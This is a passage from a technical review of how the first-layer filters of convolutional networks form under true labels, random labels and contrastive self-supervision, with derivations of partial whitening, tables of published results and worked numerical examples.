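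*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) offers a prediction that one can compute before a layer trains. It considers fully connected networks that start from very small weights and train one layer at a time. Early in training, each layer aligns with the leading eigenvectors of a label-weighted covariance matrix, in which each example counts in proportion to its label. This suggests how random labels could produce reproducible weights in deeper layers. If the labels are 1 or −1 at random, the weighted matrix is zero on average, as *Less Data, Faster Training* notes, but a finite training set leaves a random remainder M. For n centred Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the average of M² is

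(tr(Σ) · Σ + 2Σ²)/n

which has the same eigenvectors as Σ. A single set of random labels picks out somewhat arbitrary directions, but it favours those in which the input varies most. If a few directions hold most of the variance, different sets of random labels should lead to similar weights, as they did in the early and middle layers of Guth and Ménard's networks, although those networks do not meet the conditions of the theory.

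Memorization may undo some of this early agreement. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares true and random labels in a fully connected network, a VGG network and a recurrent network. With true labels, the inner layers have low rank, meaning that a few directions dominate their weights, and neighbouring layers become aligned and stay aligned. With random labels, the rank is much higher, and the alignment between layers appears but fades later in training. The difference between true and random labels in deeper layers may therefore depend on the stage of training, and Guth and Ménard compared only fully trained networks.

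## The frequency sensitivity of the first layer under true and random labels

The alignment proof determines the directions along which first-layer filters vary, but not the strength of each. Maennel and colleagues found in 2020 that this strength tends to rise and then fall as the variance of the data increases, but they left open whether a formula could describe the curve. Chowers and Weiss derived one for a network without rectifiers. It also fits the first layers of ordinary networks, which are nearly the same under true and random labels. They then constructed labels for which this agreement does not hold.

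### The energy profile

The energy profile of a layer with K filters has one entry for each principal component u_i of the training patches:

e_i = √( (1/K) Σ_k (w_kᵀ u_i)² )

Each entry in the profile is the root-mean-square amount of one principal component in the layer's filters. For colour images, the profile has 27 entries for 3×3 filters and 147 for 7×7 filters. The principal components of photographic patches are approximately waves of different spatial frequencies, so the profile shows how sensitive the layer is to slow and fast variation across the image. If the filters average zero, the profile has the same values as the transfer function of Maennel's group.

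Chowers and Weiss compare two layers by the correlation coefficient between their profiles. The hypothetical populations A and B from the first section have the profiles (2, 1, 0.5) and (1, 2, 0.5) for the flat, slope and bump patterns. Their correlation is only 0.14, while their similarity under Guth and Ménard's covariance measure is 0.81. The correlation is therefore a fairly strict test of whether the same patterns are strong in both layers.

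The comparison is designed to ignore the order of the filters, which the profile averages over, and their overall size, which does not affect a correlation. It also ignores rotations of the set of filters, such as the sums and differences in the first section, because these leave the profile unchanged.

The profile also doesn't measure whether two components tend to occur together. Suppose the flat pattern and the slope vary independently in one layer, and in another every filter contains equal amounts of both. The two layers can have the same profile even though their eigenvectors differ. Matching profiles are therefore evidence about the strengths of the directions. The claim that the directions themselves match still depends on the alignment proof and the misalignment scores.

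### Agreement across seeds, architectures and labels

The correlations between trained networks are high. CelebA, the one new dataset in the table, is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

| What differs between the networks | Correlation between energy profiles |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Architecture (VGG or ResNet) | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| True or random labels, CIFAR10 | 0.90 |
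| True or random labels, CIFAR100 | 0.91 |
| True or random labels, CelebA | 0.96 |

The labels have some effect on the profile, since the profiles for true and random labels on CIFAR10 agree less well than those of two networks that differ only in their starting weights. But replacing all the labels with random ones changes the profile no more than switching from VGG to ResNet does. ResNets trained on different datasets also had very similar profiles.

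The correlation between a trained layer and an untrained one is near zero. This is not very informative, because an untrained profile is flat apart from chance fluctuations and so has no shape to correlate with. The near-zero value shows that the trained profile is not flat, but the main finding is the agreement between separately trained networks.

### Accuracy with a frozen random first layer

Two results are evidence against the idea that every network learns this profile because it is the best one for recognizing objects. The first is that networks trained on random labels learn it too, although they have no objects to recognize. The second comes from a more direct test, in which Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR10, once normally and once with the first layer frozen at its random starting values. The differences in accuracy and loss between the two versions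 shrank as the networks got deeper, until they almost disappeared. Deep networks evidently don't need the learned profile to perform well, yet they develop it whenever their first layer is free to change.

Yosinski and colleagues had obtained a different result on ImageNet. When they froze random filters in the first one or two layers of an AlexNet-type network, accuracy dropped quickly, and with three or more random layers it was close to chance. They caution that other layer sizes or initial weights might work much better, and their network with three random layers had failed to converge during training.

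The size of the filters may explain much of the discrepancy. The 64 random 3×3 filters in the first layer of a VGG network are more than enough to span all 27 directions of a colour patch, so the next layer can recombine their outputs and recover nearly everything in the patch. AlexNet's first layer has only 96 filters, each 11×11 with 363 weights. Random filters of that size miss most directions, and the directions they cover may not be the useful ones.

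Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, provide evidence that later layers can compensate in this way. They froze every spatial filter in a network at random values and trained only the other weights, including the 1×1 convolutions. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in networks such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, which place a 1×1 convolution after each spatial one, and by at least 16 points in networks without that arrangement. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3.21 to 8.19 points in networks with that arrangement and by 35.34 points in ResNet-18, which lacks it.

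This is because adding a 1×1 convolution after a set of filters is equivalent to applying new filters that are weighted sums of the old ones. The equivalence is exact only if no rectifier or normalization comes in between. When Gavrikov and Keuper gave a 20-layer ResNet 128 times as many random filters to combine, it classified 91.89 percent of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 91.60 percent for the ordinary version. The gap also shrank with depth, as it did for the frozen VGG networks, and grew with filter size.

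So the learned profile is unnecessary for good accuracy, at least with small filters. It can still be useful during training. Gradient descent changes the filters only in ways that locally reduce the training loss, and the first layer can help reduce that loss even if later layers could have done so without its help.

### The formula for a linear network

To find out what gradient descent does to the profile, Chowers and Weiss analyse a network simple enough to solve. It has one convolutional layer and no rectifier. It averages each channel over all positions and adds up the channels, so its output for an image x is

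ŷ(x) = Σ_k w_kᵀ p̄(x)

where p̄(x) is the average of all the patches in the image. Training reduces the squared difference between this output and a numerical label.

All the filters enter the sum in the same way, so they receive the same adjustment at every step. Each trained filter is therefore its own starting value plus a learned part that all the filters share. Let λ_i be the strength (standard deviation) of component i in the patches, and η the learning rate. Along component i, each step closes a fraction ηλ_i² of the remaining gap between the shared part and its final value. After t steps, a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t of the original gap has closed, so strong components converge first.

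The final value along component i is b_i/λ_i², where b_i is the average product of the label and the amount of that component in the average patch. If the label has nothing to do with that amount, b_i is a product of chance, and its typical size is proportional to λ_i. The final value is then proportional to 1/λ_i. Apart from a small random term left over from the starting weights, this gives the energy profile

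e_i = c · |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i

with the same constant c for every component. (The η in this formula also absorbs constants such as the number of filters.) No property of the labels appears in it except through c.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the patches have three components with strengths 2, 1 and 0.1. With c = 1, the profile develops as follows.

| Patch strength λ | Profile after 10 steps | Profile after 1,000 steps | Profile in the limit |
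|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 6.32 | 10 |

After 10 steps, the profile peaks at the middle component. The weight on the strongest component has nearly converged, but its final value is small because a small weight on a strong signal has a large effect. The weight on the weakest component has moved only 1 percent of the way to its final value.

This is the rise and fall that Maennel and colleagues observed. When λ is small, the formula gives approximately ηtλ, which rises with λ, and when λ is large, it gives approximately 1/λ, which falls. The peak is near λ = 1.1/√(ηt), so training four times as long moves it to half the patch strength. Their informal explanation for the rise, that strong directions produce larger gradients, agrees with the formula. In the linear network, the fall occurs because each direction stops growing at its own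 final value, which is smaller for stronger directions. This suggests a simpler explanation than competition between directions.

The formula may also explain why the curve only rose or only fell in some of their experiments. Data whose variances are all fairly large cover only the falling part. In the linear network, a wider layer learns faster because all its filters push the output in the same direction, so its curve should peak at a lower patch strength. Of the two networks that Maennel's group trained on data with the same covariance, only the wider one had a falling part. But that network was also trained on more examples, and both networks were nonlinear and fully connected.

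### From partial to full whitening

In the limit of long training, the profile is inversely proportional to the patch strengths. A component's strength in the layer's output is its strength in the patches times its strength in the filters. In the example, this product is 1 for all three components (2 × 0.5, 1 × 1 and 0.1 × 10), so they end up equally strong, as in whitening. After only 10 steps, the products are 0.99, 0.65 and 0.01. The layer has begun to even out the strong components but still suppresses the weak one, which is usually called partial whitening.

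Whitening weakens the gradual variations that dominate photographs, which makes values at neighbouring positions less predictable from each other. Chowers and Weiss found that in networks trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, first-layer activations were less correlated across positions than the original pixels or the outputs of untrained filters (averaged over 100 random seeds).

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of vision should remove such redundancy, and engineers have long whitened images before training on them. Here the whitening emerges during training, even though the objective rewards only correct labels. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) derives partial whitening for networks that train without labels.

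The decorrelation is spatial and does not necessarily extend across channels. In the linear network, the learned part of every filter is the same, so all the channels carry nearly the same signal. Real first layers contain visibly different filters, but we cannot tell from the energy profile how decorrelated their channels are.

Partial whitening would also help explain why the first layer was the exception in Guth and Ménard's comparison of spatial eigenvectors. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) measures the strength of nine fixed patterns, ordered from smooth to rough, in the 3×3 filters of VGG-11. Training on ImageNet shifted the filters toward the smooth patterns in every layer except the first, and training on CIFAR10 did so in layers two to six. The slow variations in raw pixels are so strong that they need little weight in a first-layer filter.

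### How far the derivation applies to photographs

The proof assumes that the patches in an image are uncorrelated, which is far from true when they overlap. When a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one moves across an image one pixel at a time, nearly every pixel is added once and subtracted once, so the average response depends only on the borders. A linear network that averages over all positions could therefore hardly use edges. A rectifier prevents this cancellation by discarding the negative responses before the averaging.

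A single chance product b_i typically differs from its expected size by about three quarters of that size, even with many patches, because more data shrink the spread and the expected size at the same rate. This contradicts Chowers and Weiss's argument that each product comes close to its expected size given enough patches. Their formula is sound as an average over many sets of random labels, but the profile of one linear network with one output would be ragged. Networks with ten or a thousand outputs may average over enough of these products to look smooth.

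The formula can also work for true labels, because it requires only that b_i be proportional to λ_i, not that b_i be pure chance. This proportionality also holds if the label is about equally correlated with every component. The formula becomes less accurate when a few components are much more informative than the rest.

Because of these gaps, the linear derivation does not prove that the formula describes networks such as VGG or ResNet, so this has to be tested empirically.

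### Fits to VGG and ResNet

To compare the formula with real networks, Chowers and Weiss fixed one learning rate for all datasets and searched for the number of steps t that gave the best match. The correlation was 0.94 for VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR10 and 0.96 for those trained on CelebA. For five models trained on ImageNet, it averaged 0.90. For networks trained to separate just two CIFAR10 classes, it ranged from 0.91 for dogs and frogs to 0.96 for birds and planes. Untrained filters reached only about 0.1, so choosing t freely does not by itself produce a good fit.

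The fitted t measures how far whitening has progressed, not the actual number of training steps, so the formula gives a family of possible profiles but does not determine which one a network will have. These profiles can be very different. In the example above, the profile after 10 steps and the limiting profile have a correlation of −0.95. The close agreement between networks therefore also requires that they stop at similar stages of whitening, which the theory does not explain.

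### Changing the labels and the patches

A formula with a free parameter can fit many smooth curves, so the strongest evidence comes from two experiments in which Chowers and Weiss changed the data and checked whether the profile changed as their account implies.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the CIFAR10 photographs but replaced the labels. They chose a principal component of the patches, summed the squared projections of each image's patches onto it, and sorted the images by this total. The tenth of the images with the highest totals became one class, the next tenth another, and so on. Repeating this for each of the 27 components gave 27 datasets whose labels depended on local patterns.

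The correlation between the profiles under these labels and under random labels fell to about zero for the 15th component. It also fell for other components, and it fell furthest for those that a network trained on random labels barely learns. This makes sense, since the network then has to strengthen a pattern that ordinary training leaves weak.

The experiment shows that the labels can affect the first layer even when the images and architecture stay the same. True and random labels normally give similar profiles because a small patch carries little information about the object's class, and the similarity disappears when the patch becomes informative. Small patches may be more informative in some practical tasks than in object recognition. Detecting blur or noise, for example, depends on how much fine detail the patches contain.

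However, the experiment tests the formula itself less directly. The proof requires only that labels be uncorrelated with the amount of a component, while the new labels depend on the square of that amount, or its energy. A photograph and its mirror image contain opposite amounts of a horizontal slope but the same energy along it, so energy labels can satisfy the assumption, at least for patterns of this kind. A linear network would learn nothing from such labels, but the VGG networks responded to them because their rectifiers let them detect energy. The result supports the general explanation that profiles agree when patches carry little information about labels, but it also shows that the formula's stated condition is too weak for nonlinear networks.

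The other experiment changed the images but not the labels. Chowers and Weiss multiplied one component of every patch by a constant α greater than 1, which multiplies its variance by α². They also adjusted the stride of the first-layer filters so that overlap between the altered patches would not interfere. This does not change the relation between patches and labels, so the profiles for true and random labels should both shift but still agree.

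Strengthening a component can raise or lower its entry, depending on where the component lies on the curve. In the three-component example, strengthening the weakest component from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its entry after 10 steps from 0.10 to 0.45, while doubling the strongest from 2 to 4 lowers its entry from 0.50 to 0.25. In the experiment, the profiles for true and random labels remained similar, and the formula matched both when it used the altered variance. Because the experiment changed the patch statistics directly, this is good evidence that they cause the profile.

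### The dispute with Bansal and colleagues

Networks pretrained on random labels sometimes learn a new task faster. According to Chowers and Weiss, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) offers one explanation, that a first layer trained on random labels resembles an untrained one. Chowers and Weiss consider this refuted by their own results.

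Bansal and colleagues stitched networks together, connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a 1×1 convolution with batch normalization on both sides. They trained only this connection and recorded how much the error increased. When they joined the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 to the later layers of one trained on CIFAR10, the error rose little if they replaced only the first few layers. The early layers of the trained network were also similar to random ones under centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between activations. Bansal and colleagues concluded that early layers behave much like a randomly initialized network.

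That comparison used true labels, but Bansal and colleagues also tested the early layers of networks trained on partly or entirely random labels. With 10 or 50 percent of the labels random, the first half of the layers worked about as well when stitched as those of a normal network, but with 100 percent they did not. The similarity at 50 percent, at least as judged by stitching, bears on Guth and Ménard's suggestion that the form of the channel weights depends on the amount of label noise.

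Chowers and Weiss have the better evidence on what the filters look like. If training on random labels left the first layer unchanged, its profile would be flat and could not have a correlation of 0.90 or more with the profile for true labels. Maennel and colleagues reproduced the speed-up from the covariance of random-label filters, which also suggests that training on random labels changes the first layer.

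Very different filters can still give a low stitching error. Ignoring the rectifier, the 1×1 convolution could recombine untrained filters into trained ones and reproduce any whitening they perform. Stitching measures whether later layers can use the early layers' output, while the energy profile measures how strongly the filters respond to each component. The frozen VGG networks support Bansal's group on whether later layers can use that output, since a deep network performed about as well with random first-layer filters as with learned ones.

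## Filters learned by contrastive learning, and whether random labels amount to self-supervision

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. For example, a network can learn to predict how a program has rotated a photograph, which requires no human labelling. Random labels also require no human labelling, and networks trained on them still develop spatial filters that reflect the images. Guth and Ménard therefore write that random-label training can be considered a self-supervised task that compresses the data. How well the comparison holds depends on what each task forces a network to do, which data augmentation changes considerably.

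### From random labels to one label per image

A network that fits random labels has to tell images apart, but it also has to group unrelated images. With 50,000 CIFAR10 images and ten random classes, about 5,000 images share each label. With more classes, fewer images share each label. Exemplar-CNN is the limiting case, where each image has its own label and the network no longer has to group unrelated images.

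Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut 32×32-pixel patches from unlabelled photographs and made 100 to 150 altered versions of each by shifting, scaling and rotating it and changing its contrast and colour. All the versions of one patch formed a class, and the larger networks learned to distinguish 16,000 such classes. *Unsupervised feature learning by augmenting single images* (2013) already describes this kind of training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used real labels only afterwards, to fit a simple classifier to the network's features. The largest network reached 74.2 percent on STL-10, a ten-class collection of photographs, compared with 70.1 percent for the best supervised method they list.

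This task requires the network to assign even nearly identical patches to different classes, a weakness that is the reverse of the problem with random labels. This happens more often as the number of patches grows, and a small network stopped improving at about 8,000 classes.

Dosovitskiy's group also trained this small network on patches from STL-10, CIFAR10 and Caltech-101, another photograph collection, and reported that the first-layer filters differed qualitatively between the three. This is evidence against universal filters, but not very strong evidence, because they compared individual 5×5 filters by eye, which can hide agreement between the eigenvectors. The differences also had little effect on accuracy. The network trained on CIFAR10 patches reached 64.5 percent on STL-10, close to the 67.1 percent reached by the network trained on STL-10 patches.

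### What augmentation adds to a random label

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, show exactly how augmentation makes random labels informative by splitting the squared error into two parts. Let f₁, …, f_B be a network's outputs for B altered versions of an image, f̄ their average and y the label. Then

(1/B) Σ_a ‖f_a − y‖² = (1/(2B²)) Σ_a Σ_b ‖f_a − f_b‖² + ‖y − f̄‖²

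The first term on the right measures how much the outputs for the different versions differ, and it does not contain the label. The network can reduce this term only by making those outputs more similar. If two versions give the outputs 0.2 and 0.6 and the label is 1, the error is 0.40. The difference between the outputs accounts for 0.04 of this, and the distance between their average and the label accounts for the other 0.36. Without augmentation, the error consists only of the second part.

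To measure the effect, Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10 and then classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Training | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2 | 71.9 |
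| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3 | 89.0 |

Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features far worse than those of an untrained network. The damage was mostly in the later layers. Accuracy fell only from 36.9 to 34.3 percent with features from the first of ResNet-18's four stages, but from 36.2 to 14.9 percent with features from the fourth. With augmentation, the features were much better than untrained ones, even though the network still memorized every random label. The small classifier on top memorized the labels, while the convolutional layers hardly adapted to them.

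Images that share a random label need to have more in common than their true class for a network to learn useful features from them. In another experiment, Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR10 images and replaced the altered copies of each image with up to 50 other photographs of the same kind of object, so a picture of a cat shared its random label with pictures of other cats. The resulting features gave an accuracy of only 12.4 percent, compared with 54.7 percent when the network was trained on ordinary altered copies of 1,000 images.

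Their explanation is that a network can memorize 50,000 pictures, but not an unlimited number of altered versions of them. When they gave every altered version its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of versions grew, and eventually the network could not fit them within the training time. But if all versions of an image share a label, the network can fit the labels by responding to what the versions have in common. Two crops of the same photograph have much more in common, pixel by pixel, than photographs of different cats.

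This kind of learning can take a long time to start. In these CIFAR10 runs, neither the training loss nor the features improved for about 3,000 passes through the data, then both improved quickly. The augmentation, which included colour changes and blends of two images, was also stronger than Guth and Ménard's crops and flips, so the features of their networks may have benefited less.

### The contrastive loss

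Contrastive learning dispenses with labels and compares images directly. The network turns each image x into a short list of numbers y(x), its representation. Training pulls the representations of an image and its altered copy Tx together and pushes those of different images apart. A standard loss for this, which Torralba and Weiss take as their starting point, is the average of

−log [ e^(−t‖y(Tx) − y(x)‖²) / ( e^(−t‖y(Tx) − y(x)‖²) + Σ_x′ e^(−t‖y(x) − y(x′)‖²) ) ]

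where x′ runs over other images and t sets how quickly the terms shrink with distance. The fraction is the probability of picking the altered copy out of a line-up with the other images. Suppose t = 1 and there are two other images, each at a squared distance of 2. If the copy coincides with the original, the probability is 1/(1 + 2e⁻²), or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If the copy is at a squared distance of 1, the probability drops to 0.58 and the loss rises to 0.55.

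Contrastive learning is close to Exemplar-CNN, which treats each image as its own class. A network that perfectly fits ten random classes gives identical outputs for one in ten pairs of different images, whereas the contrastive loss pushes apart the outputs for any two different images.

Torralba and Weiss replace the part of the loss that pushes images apart with a simpler expression. If the representation is Gaussian and the number of other images is large, this part depends only on the variances s_i of the representation along its principal directions:

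−½ Σ_i [ log(s_i + ε) + s_i/(s_i + ε) ], with ε = 1/(2t)

They hold the total variance at 1, since otherwise a network could lower the loss by making all its outputs larger. Both terms in the brackets grow more slowly as s_i increases, so moving variance from a strong direction to a weak one always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when the variance is equal in every direction, meaning the representation is white. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the simplified loss gave almost the same recognition accuracy as the original.

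### Why waves are optimal filters

To predict the filters, Torralba and Weiss assume that the images are stationary, meaning their statistics are the same at every position. For example, neighbouring pixels should be as correlated on the left side of a picture as on the right.

The consequence is easiest to derive for a signal of N numbers arranged in a circle. Let X_k be its Fourier coefficient for the wave with k cycles, a complex number that records the wave's strength and position. Shifting the signal by s places multiplies X_k by e^(−2πiks/N), so it multiplies the product of X_k and the complex conjugate of X_j by e^(−2πi(k−j)s/N). In a stationary dataset, a shift cannot change the average of this product, so the average must be zero when k and j differ, which means that different waves are uncorrelated. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of all the pixels, and in large images such sums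 are approximately Gaussian. Torralba and Weiss use an existing theorem to show that nearly all pairs of coefficients become independent in the limit of large images. In the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, most coefficients were close to Gaussian, and the strengths of different waves were almost uncorrelated.

Let g_k be the average power of wave k, that is, the average of |X_k|² over the dataset. For simple augmentations, an optimal representation measures a set of waves and has the entries

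y_k = |X_k|² / g_k

up to an overall scale. Shifting an image around the circle changes the positions of its waves but not their power. A change of brightness affects only the constant component, which the representation leaves out, and a change of contrast multiplies all the entries by the same factor, which a final rescaling removes. An image and its altered copy therefore have the same representation. The entries are also independent, and the power of a Gaussian coefficient has a standard deviation equal to its average, so dividing by g_k gives every entry the same variance. Both parts of the loss are then as small as possible.

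A simple network can compute this representation. Its filters are sinusoids, each with a single frequency and orientation. It squares the filters' responses, averages the squares over all positions and rescales the averages in a linear layer. If it uses a rectifier instead of squaring, it measures the amplitude |X_k| and divides it by √g_k.

For these augmentations any set of waves is optimal, so the theory does not yet determine which ones a network should learn. Adding noise to the shifted images narrows the choice. The noise models the effect of ordinary cropping, where some content leaves at one edge and new content enters at the other. It makes weak waves unreliable, so the best network ignores them. Suppose four waves have average powers of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, and the noise drowns out the last. A network that ignores this wave and evens out the others has sensitivities in the ratio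 0.01 : 0.1 : 1 : 0, so it is most sensitive to the weakest wave it can measure reliably. In photographs, where power falls with frequency, this is a wave of intermediate frequency. The result is partial whitening, which Chowers and Weiss also found under classification losses.

The theorem shows that sinusoids reach the optimum, but other filters might reach it too, because the final layer can recombine their outputs. Torralba and Weiss prove that the filters must be sinusoids only if the network has as many filters as outputs and its final layer is frozen as a random rotation. They also find that when the final layer starts from large random weights, gradient descent barely changes it and learns mostly by changing the filters.

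### Filters learned from photographs and from noise

The experiments used this simple network with 256 filters of 11×11 pixels, followed by either squaring or a rectifier, averaging over all positions, and 32 outputs. Torralba and Weiss trained it on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, ImageNet and six sets of artificial images, which were either fractal noise with different power spectra or "dead leaves" (piles of overlapping simple shapes). Most runs used grey images. In the main experiment, the two versions of an image were crops 84 percent of its size.

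The filters became sinusoids on all nine datasets. This agreement is more specific than a match between eigenvectors because it concerns individual filters, but the networks share a type of filter, not the same set. Sinusoids can differ in frequency, orientation and phase, and the frequencies depended on the dataset's power spectrum. For fractal noise, the networks were most sensitive to a ring of frequencies, which was smaller when power fell more steeply with frequency. For CIFAR10, the preferred frequencies formed a diamond. The networks also moved to higher frequencies as they trained longer.

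In colour images, each sinusoid varied along only one of three colour axes: light to dark, red to green, or blue to yellow. In natural images, variations along these axes are approximately uncorrelated with one another, so the theory applies to each axis separately.

The result also held across different augmentations. Blurring, inverting the contrast and combining several changes all gave sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids. With horizontal flips, some filters combined a sinusoid with its mirror image, so they responded equally to a picture and its flipped copy.

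Sinusoids appeared even when the two versions of each image were identical. The part of the loss that pulls versions together is then zero whatever the network does, so the part that pushes different images apart was enough to produce sinusoids. The network's averaging over all positions helped, because it already makes the output nearly independent of where a pattern occurs. This averaging may also explain why sinusoids appeared on the CelebA face photographs, which are far from stationary because the faces are centred.

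### Localized filters under standard augmentation

The usual augmentations for contrastive learning include flips, strong colour changes, and random crops of varying size and shape that are scaled to a common size. Torralba and Weiss found that these augmentations made the filters much more localized, with their weights concentrated in a small part of the 11×11 window. They presume that such filters respond more consistently to two versions of the same image.

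Scaling is a likely reason. Enlarging a picture by 40 percent turns a stripe pattern that repeats every five pixels into one that repeats every seven. A sinusoid that fills the filter responds to a narrow band of frequencies and may not respond to the enlarged pattern. A wave with only one or two cycles responds to a broader band, so its response changes less. The experiment did not vary the scaling alone, so the colour changes could also have contributed.

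This exception matters because the stripes in AlexNet's first layer are localized too, while the theory for simple augmentations, like the theorem of Marchetti and colleagues, predicts extended waves. The theory uses only the power spectrum, so it predicts the same filters for photographs as for noise with the same spectrum. Such noise has no edges, which form where many waves line up.

A layer of localized filters can still have nearly the same covariance eigenvectors as a layer of extended waves. If a layer contains the same short wave at every position in the window, in equal numbers, the covariance between two weights depends only on the distance between them, apart from border effects. By the same argument as for stationary images, the eigenvectors are then approximately extended waves. The augmentation could therefore change every filter while leaving the principal directions of the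 population almost the same. Torralba and Weiss did not compute the eigenvectors, so their experiments do not show whether this happened.

### How much whitening contributes to recognition

Torralba and Weiss classified CIFAR10 images by their nearest neighbours, as Anagnostidis's group did, and found that contrastive training made even this simple network considerably more accurate. To find out how much of the gain came from whitening, they also classified the images without a network. They projected each image onto the 32 strongest principal components of the dataset and rescaled these to nearly equal strength, with less weight on the weakest. This method was 47 percent accurate, or 45 percent without flipped copies of the training images.

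For most augmentations, the trained networks with rectifiers did about as well as partial whitening, and Torralba and Weiss conclude that most of the networks' improvement comes from such whitening. This is plausible, but equal accuracy does not prove it, because the two methods discard different information and could succeed for different reasons. The principal components of whole images retain the positions of things, while the network averages over position. With the standard augmentations, the networks did better than whitening, so their localized filters captured something more.

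All these accuracies are low compared with the 76.2 percent that Anagnostidis and colleagues obtained from random labels and augmentation. Their network was a full ResNet-18, so most of the difference probably depends on deeper layers, which the theory of sinusoids and whitening does not cover.

### Learning from noise images and from a single image

The experiments on artificial images followed up *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), in which Baradad, Wulff and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks by contrastive learning on 1.3 million artificial images, then fitted a linear classifier for ImageNet to the networks' features. Accuracy was 4.4 percent with an untrained network, 20.0 percent after training on dead leaves images, and 38.1 percent after training on images from an untrained image generator adjusted to produce oriented structures. Training on a mixture of four artificial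 datasets gave 40.1 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for ImageNet's own photographs.

The two studies disagree about the importance of the power spectrum. Torralba and Weiss found that, in single-layer networks, noise was more useful for recognizing CIFAR10 images if its spectrum was closer to that of CIFAR10. Baradad and colleagues found only a weak correlation between spectrum and accuracy, as long as the spectrum was roughly natural. The diversity of the images and their similarity to the test images predicted accuracy better. Network depth may explain the difference, because a single layer followed by averaging can use little besides the strength of each frequency, while a deep network can also use shapes and their arrangement.

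In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) cropped, scaled, rotated and recoloured a single photograph to make as many training images as ImageNet contains. They then trained AlexNet networks on these images with three self-supervised methods. One of them, DeepCluster, alternates between sorting the images into groups by their current features and training the network to predict the groups. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a linear classifier at recognizing ImageNet classes from the output of different layers.

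| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 14.1 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 30.6 |
| True labels, all of ImageNet | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 50.5 |

One photograph was as good as 1.28 million labelled photographs for training the first layer. A single detailed photograph evidently contains most of the image statistics that early filters depend on. Labels made a large difference in the fifth layer, and adding more unlabelled photographs closed only part of the gap.

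The first-layer filters learned from one photograph looked much like supervised ones, with stripes and blobs of colour. But their appearance was a poor guide to their usefulness. One method produced many clear edge detectors and another mostly small, repetitive dots, yet linear classifiers did about equally well with both.

Augmentation was essential here. In a smaller test on CIFAR10, first-layer features trained on copies of one unaltered image reached 57.9 percent accuracy, almost the same as random filters at 57.8 percent. Random scaling alone raised accuracy to 67.9 percent. But with only one image, augmentation also supplied all the variety in the training set, so the test does not show whether the network benefited from learning to ignore the changes or just from seeing more patches.

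*Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) shows first-layer filters from ResNet-18 networks trained on chest X-rays and on tissue slides. Filters learned through rotation prediction and SimCLR, a contrastive method, resembled the supervised filters more closely than those learned from jigsaw-like puzzles did. The self-supervised task therefore seems to affect the first layer, but the comparison uses only 16 randomly chosen filters per network and has no numerical measure. It also cannot distinguish a difference in eigenvectors from a difference in individual filters.

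### Where random labels resemble self-supervision

Anagnostidis and colleagues also measured whether training on random labels makes a network's features less sensitive to alterations of an image. They divided the average distance between the features of two altered versions of an image by the average distance between the features of different images. A smaller ratio means less sensitivity. The ratio was 0.87 for an untrained ResNet-18 and 0.68 after training on random labels with augmentation, almost the same as the 0.69 for true labels with augmentation. In this respect, training on random labels with augmentation works like a self-supervised task. Training on random labels without augmentation raised the ratio to 0.99, so the features of two versions of one image were, on average, almost as far apart as those of two different images.

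Guth and Ménard made their remark about self-supervision in connection with their spatial filters, and they turned off augmentation for that experiment. The training therefore lacked the part of self-supervision that makes features useful for recognition, and only required the network to tell images apart. In the single-layer networks of Torralba and Weiss, that requirement alone was enough to produce sinusoids, so it may also be enough to produce the spatial eigenvectors of a VGG network. However, Torralba and Weiss did not train on random labels, and their proofs do not cover that case.

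The comparison is closer for the channel-weight experiments, which kept crops and flips. But about 1,280 unrelated ImageNet photographs shared each random label, and the channel weights learned from these labels had little in common with those learned from true labels. Guth and Ménard still suggest that their shared encoding explains why self-supervised learning works, although they trained no network with a contrastive loss. If a contrastive version of their network learned channel weights like those from true labels, that would support their explanation. If its weights were closer to those from random labels, the explanation would fail, but there would be a stronger case for describing random labels as self-supervision.

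## Filter statistics that transfer between networks or are written down without training

If the statistics of spatial filters depend little on the images and labels, statistics measured in one network should be usable in another. Trockman and colleagues tried this in 2022, using the covariance matrices of trained networks' filters to draw the starting filters of new networks. They then replaced the measured matrices with a formula. Both methods usually helped, and some networks did well even with the filters frozen at their starting values. But other researchers have frozen all of a network's spatial filters at purely random values and often lost little accuracy, so a network may not need the structure that trained filters share.

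### Sampling filters from a trained network's covariance

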